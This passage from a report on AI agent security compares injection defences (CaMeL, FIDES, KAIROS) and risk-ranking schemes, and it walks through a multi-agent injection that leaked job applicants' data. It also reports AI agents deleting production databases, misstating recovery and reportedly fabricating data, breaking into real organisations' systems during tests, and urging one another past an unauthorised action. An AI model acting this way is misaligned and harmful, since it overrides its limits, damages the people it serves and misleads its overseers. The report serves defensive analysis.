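CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agents using GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result in a separate test, where none of the 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both research groups compared CaMeL with a system of their own, so they had an interest in finding its weaknesses. Hempel and colleagues also ran each test only once and had nobody to approve blocked actions. A real user could have approved some of them, allowing more tasks to be completed, but would have been interrupted more often.

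CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent. Its developers reported about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Open-ended work is harder for a system that writes its program in advance. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plans as it learns more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, and its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. Much of each program deals with situations that might appear on the screen.

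Attackers may also corrupt the information an agent relies on without giving it instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL's normal mode.

A firm can't assume that several CaMeL agents will be secure together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the applications in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, including an injection from the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies to test whether separating the models was enough.

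Their solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the new design made agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models.

Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, gives up part of the guarantee to keep an agent useful. Software at the edge of the agent's sandbox releases actions that are based on trusted information and holds doubtful ones, while the agent continues on a temporary copy. A language model then reviews what happened and decides whether to release the held actions. With GPT-4.1, 2.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the software blocked every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7%.

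Attacks succeeded about as often in both versions, but the reviewing model reads untrusted text, so an attacker could deceive it too. In a separate test with an attacker that rewrote failed injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The firm should therefore count an agent protected this way as combined.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information came from, but it lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one recording whether the data is trusted and the other recording who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted.

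Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if the agent decided on it using trusted information. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

An ordinary agent under the first policy would lose most of its tools as soon as it opened a customer's email. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text under a variable name, as in the dual-model pattern, and leaves trusted information visible to the planning model. If the planning model needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model that returns a restricted answer. For example, the answer to whether an email contains a meeting request can be limited to "yes" or "no". An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

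Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES when both ran without policy checks. No attacks succeeded against either with the checks on. The policies therefore provided the security guarantee. The task completion rates show that hiding untrusted text let the agent complete more work under those policies.

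| Type of task | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With o1, a model that reasons before acting, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Some banking tasks failed by design because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection attack works.

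The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, and an injection can still make a summary wrong or empty.

### Use in mainstream products

McKerchar wrote in May 2026 that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. His examples were Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent, Gemini CLI and Hermes. Papers from September and October 2026 still evaluate CaMeL on benchmarks, so it probably remains mostly a research design, although a product could have adopted it since May.

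Companies have been quicker to offer simpler controls. Most harnesses have some kind of sandbox, although McKerchar notes that users often have to turn it on. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes OpenShell, a program that isolates an agent, manages its credentials and enforces policies outside the harness. An engineer could use such a program to block an agent's access to the network or a database. But sandboxes don't prevent misuse of the tools and data that the agent needs for its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, for example, that an agent allowed to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

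### Redesigning the support agent

The hypothetical firm doesn't need a general-purpose assistant to handle cracked kettles. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, a furniture shop's customer service chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest limiting each session to one customer's data and using a fixed set of permitted requests. The firm could apply the same ideas to email:

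1. Ordinary software takes one message from the mailbox and finds the customer account for the sender's address.
2. A language model with no tools reads that message and returns an order number and one of five request types, such as "damaged" or "late". Software rejects any other output.
3. The software checks that the order belongs to the customer. For a damaged item, the payment system refunds no more than the price, once per order, to the card that paid for it.
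4. The customer receives a standard reply that contains no private details beyond the order number and the amount.
5. Staff handle everything else.

The model is now input-only. It sees one message, whose contents the sender already knows, and cannot access other customers' records. The part that can pay refunds is ordinary software that receives only an order number and a category. The result is a workflow by Anthropic's definition, because a programmer has fixed the steps.

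An injection can still make the model choose the wrong category, so a customer might get a refund for an undamaged kettle, but they could also get that refund by lying. With this design, a thief can no longer use the agent to copy the customer database or send money to a new account.

The agent now does less than the firm wanted. The standard replies can't answer an unusual question or calm an angry customer, and a message about two orders has to go to a person. If staff handle a fifth of 200 daily messages at two minutes each, they spend 80 minutes a day on them. A separate model could draft these replies for staff, but it would be a combined agent, like the case summariser, and should have no way to send anything itself.

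### Human approval

Meta's rule lets an agent with all three properties operate if a person approves its actions. The harness can deterministically enforce the pause for approval, but the person may decide wrongly.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible. He later gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Neither this evidence nor the Frontier Model Forum's warning about approval fatigue measures how often people approve an agent's harmful actions. The firm could measure this by adding a few fraudulent test refunds to its clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk approves.

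Careful reviewers can also miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that many computer commands mean little to non-experts, and that a draft email may contain stolen data in invisible characters. Checking a message by voice is harder than checking it on a screen. The clerk's screen should show the amount, the order and the recipient directly from the payment system, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls how the agent describes the refund.

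Asking people to approve fewer actions leaves them more attention for each decision. In Google's approach to agent security, as Willison describes it, software checks each action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. The firm could use similar thresholds for refunds, but would also need to limit each customer's total, since a thief could otherwise make many small claims. NVIDIA reserves human approval for high-impact actions on production systems.

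McKerchar recommends tying each approval to a single request, so that an agent can't forge or reuse it. A one-time code in a chat message is a simple version, and a passkey, which people unlock with a fingerprint or face scan, is stronger. He would require the same approval for changes to the agent's tools, credentials and network rules. The agent could propose a new tool, but only a person could add it. Without this restriction, an agent that an engineer had made access-only could install a web browser and become a combined agent again.

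## Risks that the two questions miss

An agent with sensitive access can do serious harm even if no attacker reaches it. Suppose the payroll agent also submits the monthly payments without anyone's approval. An accountant asks it to "run March again for Leeds", meaning a corrected report, and it pays the Leeds staff a second time. *Introducing the ARC Framework*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, mentions a similar reported case, in which an agent called Antigravity deleted a developer's D: drive while clearing a cache.

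The payroll agent could also go beyond its authority. If a payment failed because its account lacked a permission, it might find an administrator's password on the same computer and use it. A source the firm trusts could be wrong too. If an import from the personnel system shifted one column down by a row, every salary would appear beside the wrong name, and the agent would pay the amounts shown.

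*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides the ways an agent can go wrong into failure of the agent itself, manipulation by malicious outsiders, and malfunction of a tool or resource. The two questions cover only manipulation. An agent with sensitive access but no untrusted input ranks lower because outsiders can rarely manipulate it, but that doesn't make the agent or its databases any more reliable.

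### Adding accidents to the expected loss

The earlier formula for expected loss counts only attacks. A second term can cover accidents:

expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × D + m × q × H

Here m is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, q is the chance that a task goes wrong without an attacker, and H is the average damage when one does. The second term, unlike the first, counts every loss in a year, because a wrong payment in May costs money even if there was one in March.

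The figures below are invented, and q is 1 in 5,000 for every agent.

| Agent | Tasks a year | Damage per accident | Loss from accidents | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 50,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $636,000 | $637,000 |
| Payroll agent | 250 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Public bot | 50,000 | $20 | $200 | $3,200 | $3,400 |
| Release-notes formatter | 250 | $1,000 | $50 | $100 | $150 |

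An attacker steers the support agent towards the worst thing it can do, whereas an accident usually costs the firm one mistaken refund. But a single task by the payroll agent can affect everybody's pay, so an accident there can be as bad as an attack.

The payroll agent stays in second place, but its expected loss is now three and a half times as large. If one task in 2,000 went wrong, the total would be $145,000, well above the $95,000 expected from attacks on the web-form refund agent, even though the refund agent is combined. At about one accident in 400 tasks, the payroll agent would overtake the support agent. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the payroll agent justified no spending when only attacks counted. With a total expected loss of $145,000, it would justify about $20,000, provided the money reduced accidents as effectively as attacks.

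Many defences against injection have no effect on the second term. Neither filtering hostile text nor moving the agent from the combined class to access-only will stop it from misunderstanding an accountant. Reducing H, the damage per accident, is often easier. If the payment system held each payroll run for a day so that a clerk could cancel it, H might fall to $50,000 and the yearly loss from accidents to $2,500.

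### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is allowed to change live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, instead describes permanent data loss and adds that the agent fabricated data to hide its error.

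The freeze, whatever form it took, evidently didn't stop the agent's commands from reaching the database. Replit's chief executive later announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatic separation of development and production databases, which is a deterministic control.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system used for testing) when it found that a credential didn't match. Kamel (2026), in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*, reports that the agent tried to solve the problem itself and sent the cloud provider a single command that deleted the production database. The backups were on the same storage volumes, so the command deleted them too.

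The outage lasted about 30 hours. Some car rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but Kamel says that the company found a backup several months old and permanently lost more recent records.

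Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Agents that left their test environments

Two AI developers disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems at three real organisations. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

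For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

OpenAI's agents had to get past controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed". It attributes them partly to the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. Training had also reinforced some cheating.

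A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The table gives the class that a reviewer would probably have chosen beforehand.

| Case | Hostile input from outside | Probable class | What the class would have predicted |
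|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None reported | Access-only, or combined if the agent also read outside text | Serious damage, but only if someone planted an instruction |
| PocketOS | None reported | Access-only, or combined if the agent also read outside text | Serious damage, but only if someone planted an instruction |
| Anthropic's tests | None | Neither, on the belief that there was no internet access | Little risk |
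| OpenAI's tests | None, though agents influenced one another | Neither, on the belief that isolation would hold | Little risk |

In the cases of the deleted databases, the question about sensitive access correctly identified agents that could do serious harm. But the scheme would still have ranked a coding agent that had sensitive access and no untrusted input below every agent of similar power that had both. While waiting their turn, the coding agent's owners might have checked for hostile text when they needed separate backups.

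The laboratory cases are stronger evidence against the scheme. An accurate inventory would have changed the answer for Anthropic's agents, because a live internet connection exposed them to outside text and gave them access to real systems they could damage. It might not have helped OpenAI, because its agents got around the isolation that would have justified a low rating. Anthropic concludes that advanced agents without access to sensitive information can still be a substantial threat.

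This matters less for the release-notes formatter than for an agent with a command line and a very hard task. The labs had told their models to attack something and ran them with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests.

### NVIDIA's autonomy levels

Several organisations rank agents by how freely they act. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (2025) sorts systems by who decides the next step.

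| Level | How the system runs | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one model call | Ordinary security for web services |
| 1 | Several calls follow a fixed order | Trace the data by hand and arrange the steps so that untrusted data can't reach sensitive tools |
| 2 | The model chooses between routes at fixed points | List the routes, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider approval for sensitive actions |
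| 3 | The model chooses its steps freely and can repeat them | Clean all untrusted data, track where it goes, and consider approval for sensitive actions |

The levels measure how hard it is to work out where untrusted data might go. An engineer can draw every route through a level 2 system, but a level 3 agent with four tools could make over a million sequences of ten calls, too many to check in advance. NVIDIA therefore recommends taint tracing, in which software marks a run once untrusted data has entered it and then blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again.

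NVIDIA says that more autonomy does not in itself mean more risk. Most of the risk comes from the tools, and a level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe if something checks its output before use. The levels are therefore a guide to how much analysis an agent needs, and they do not rank agents by danger. They also concern hostile data, so they do not directly estimate how often an agent will make a mistake.

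### The AWS scoping matrix

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from November 2025, separates agency, meaning what a system may do, from autonomy, meaning how far it may act without a person. It combines them into four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings:

1. With no agency, the agent finds a free time and a person books the meeting.
2. With prescribed agency, it proposes a booking and makes it once a person approves.
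3. With supervised agency, a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval.
4. With full agency, the agent notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet, and books the time without a request.

The controls become stricter with each scope. For scope 2, AWS recommends signed approvals that expire; for scope 3, live monitoring and an automatic shut-off; and for scope 4, mechanisms that halt the agent when confidence in it drops. In separate guidance, AWS puts deterministic controls outside the agent and uses the matrix to decide how rigorous they should be. At the higher scopes, people spend less time approving actions and more time auditing them.

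Unlike NVIDIA's levels, the AWS matrix also covers accidents. AWS names misinterpreted objectives as one cause of unauthorised actions. The matrix's weakness for ranking agents is that its scopes don't measure how sensitive their data is. A payroll agent that could only read salaries and search the web would probably be in scope 1 because it changes nothing, but the two questions would put it in the combined class.

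### Singapore's framework

Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework starts from what an agent can do on its own, such as running code, making payments or sending official messages. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers organisations to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical.

A firm lists an agent's capabilities, components and design, and looks up the associated risks in a register. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below a threshold it chooses. Each remaining risk comes with controls at three levels, from fundamental requirements to extra measures for high-risk systems.

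Khoo and colleagues work through two invented systems. For a research assistant that searches the web, they start with 38 possible risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. For a coding agent aimed at people who can't program, they start with 48, of which 25 pass, partly because the system's owners chose a lower threshold. One of the 25 is the deletion of files or database tables, which scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood, with the Replit case as evidence. The suggested controls include withholding write access unless the agent needs it, requiring human approval for destructive changes, and using storage that keeps old versions.

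ARC deals with accidents more thoroughly than the other schemes, because the same capability can lead to harm with or without an attacker. However, Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the approach empirically. Their draft register also lists 46 risks, fewer than the 48 they count for the coding agent.

### Where the order changes

The placements below assume that the support agent starts when an email arrives, the payroll agent starts on a set date, and an employee starts the formatter, which saves its changes without review. The public bot decides at one fixed point whether to search the firm's help pages.

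| Agent | Two questions | NVIDIA level | AWS scope | Main ARC capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Combined | 3 | 4 | Official messages, transactions, data management |
| Payroll agent | Access-only | 3 | 4 | Transactions, data management |
| Public bot | Input-only | 2 | 1 | Official messages |
| Release-notes formatter | Neither | 3 | 3 | Data management |

The payroll agent ranks as high as the support agent under both the NVIDIA and AWS classifications. This seems reasonable, because it pays a whole company without approval. If a manager had to approve each payment run, the agent would drop to scope 2.

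The formatter also changes rank, from last under the two questions to above the public bot in the NVIDIA and AWS rankings, because it works autonomously and saves what it writes. An engineer who followed either of those rankings mechanically would secure the formatter before a bot that strangers attack every week, even though the worst the formatter can do is spoil some release notes.

ARC doesn't produce a single rank, but its ratings would probably avoid that error. The payroll agent and the formatter could both overwrite data, but the firm would rate the impact as severe for salaries and minimal for release notes.

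### Coordinator agents

A coordinator agent can pass on ordinary mistakes to the agents it directs, just as it can pass on an attack.

Suppose the firm builds a month-end coordinator whose only tool sends requests to other agents. Through that tool it can tell the payroll agent to pay staff and the support agent to issue refunds. If the support agent reports back in free text, the coordinator also receives customers' words, which makes it a combined agent with more reach than any agent below it. A hurried reviewer might still place it in the class with neither property, because the tool itself gives it no private data and can't make payments.

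One misread instruction could cause errors in both agents, so H for the coordinator may be the sum of what the two could lose by accident. The ARC register lists such cascading errors, along with tasks delegated to the wrong agent and loops in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes. Its controls include circuit breakers, which stop a chain of agents when failures start to spread, and a fixed format for messages between agents. Limits in the underlying systems also help. For example, a payment system that allows only one salary payment per employee each month will block a duplicate, whichever agent made the error.

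The firm can't rely on the agents under a coordinator to question bad requests. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one exchange, an agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, and another replied with a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

### In defence of two questions

A reviewer needs few facts to answer the two questions. Placing an agent in an AWS scope requires knowing what starts the agent and which actions need approval. NVIDIA's levels require a map of the agent's possible steps, and ARC requires far more. If each of the firm's 60 agents had 40 risks to rate, at two minutes per rating, the work would take one engineer 80 hours, or two weeks.

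A reviewer can also answer the two questions from a design document, before the agent is used. Estimating q requires a record of mistakes, which a firm may not have until the agent has been working for months.

A better reason to put attacks first is that attackers can keep trying and go after the most valuable data, whereas accidents aren't targeted. For example, the value of salary data to thieves doesn't make the payroll agent more likely to misread a table.

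The scheme addresses accidents in part. The question about sensitive access identifies most of the agents that could cause a serious accident, and the minimum measures suggested earlier for access-only agents (narrow permissions and human approval for high-impact actions) are also among ARC's controls. But the scheme can't distinguish an access-only agent that writes reports from one that pays salaries.

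### When another question is worth its cost

A third question would separate them: can the agent complete a hard-to-reverse action before a person or separate software checks it? This question uses AWS's distinction between scopes 2 and 3 and adds reversibility, which the deleted databases show is important.

The firm needs to ask this question only about agents with sensitive access. The earlier example had 30 of these, so the reviewer would need two and a half hours at five minutes each. Suppose the reviewer used the question to find three access-only agents with the same figures as the payroll agent. Repairs that removed 80% of their losses from accidents would save an average of $120,000 a year.

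The question adds little at a firm where a person already approves every consequential action, because nearly every answer would be the same. It is more useful where almost every agent falls in the combined class, as in the sample for the AI Risk Quadrant, because the classes are then little help in ranking the agents.

A full assessment of autonomy and capabilities makes sense for a short list of agents: coordinators, those that use a command line to work on difficult tasks for hours, and any whose failure the firm might not survive. If five agents qualified, rating 40 ARC risks for each would take less than seven hours.
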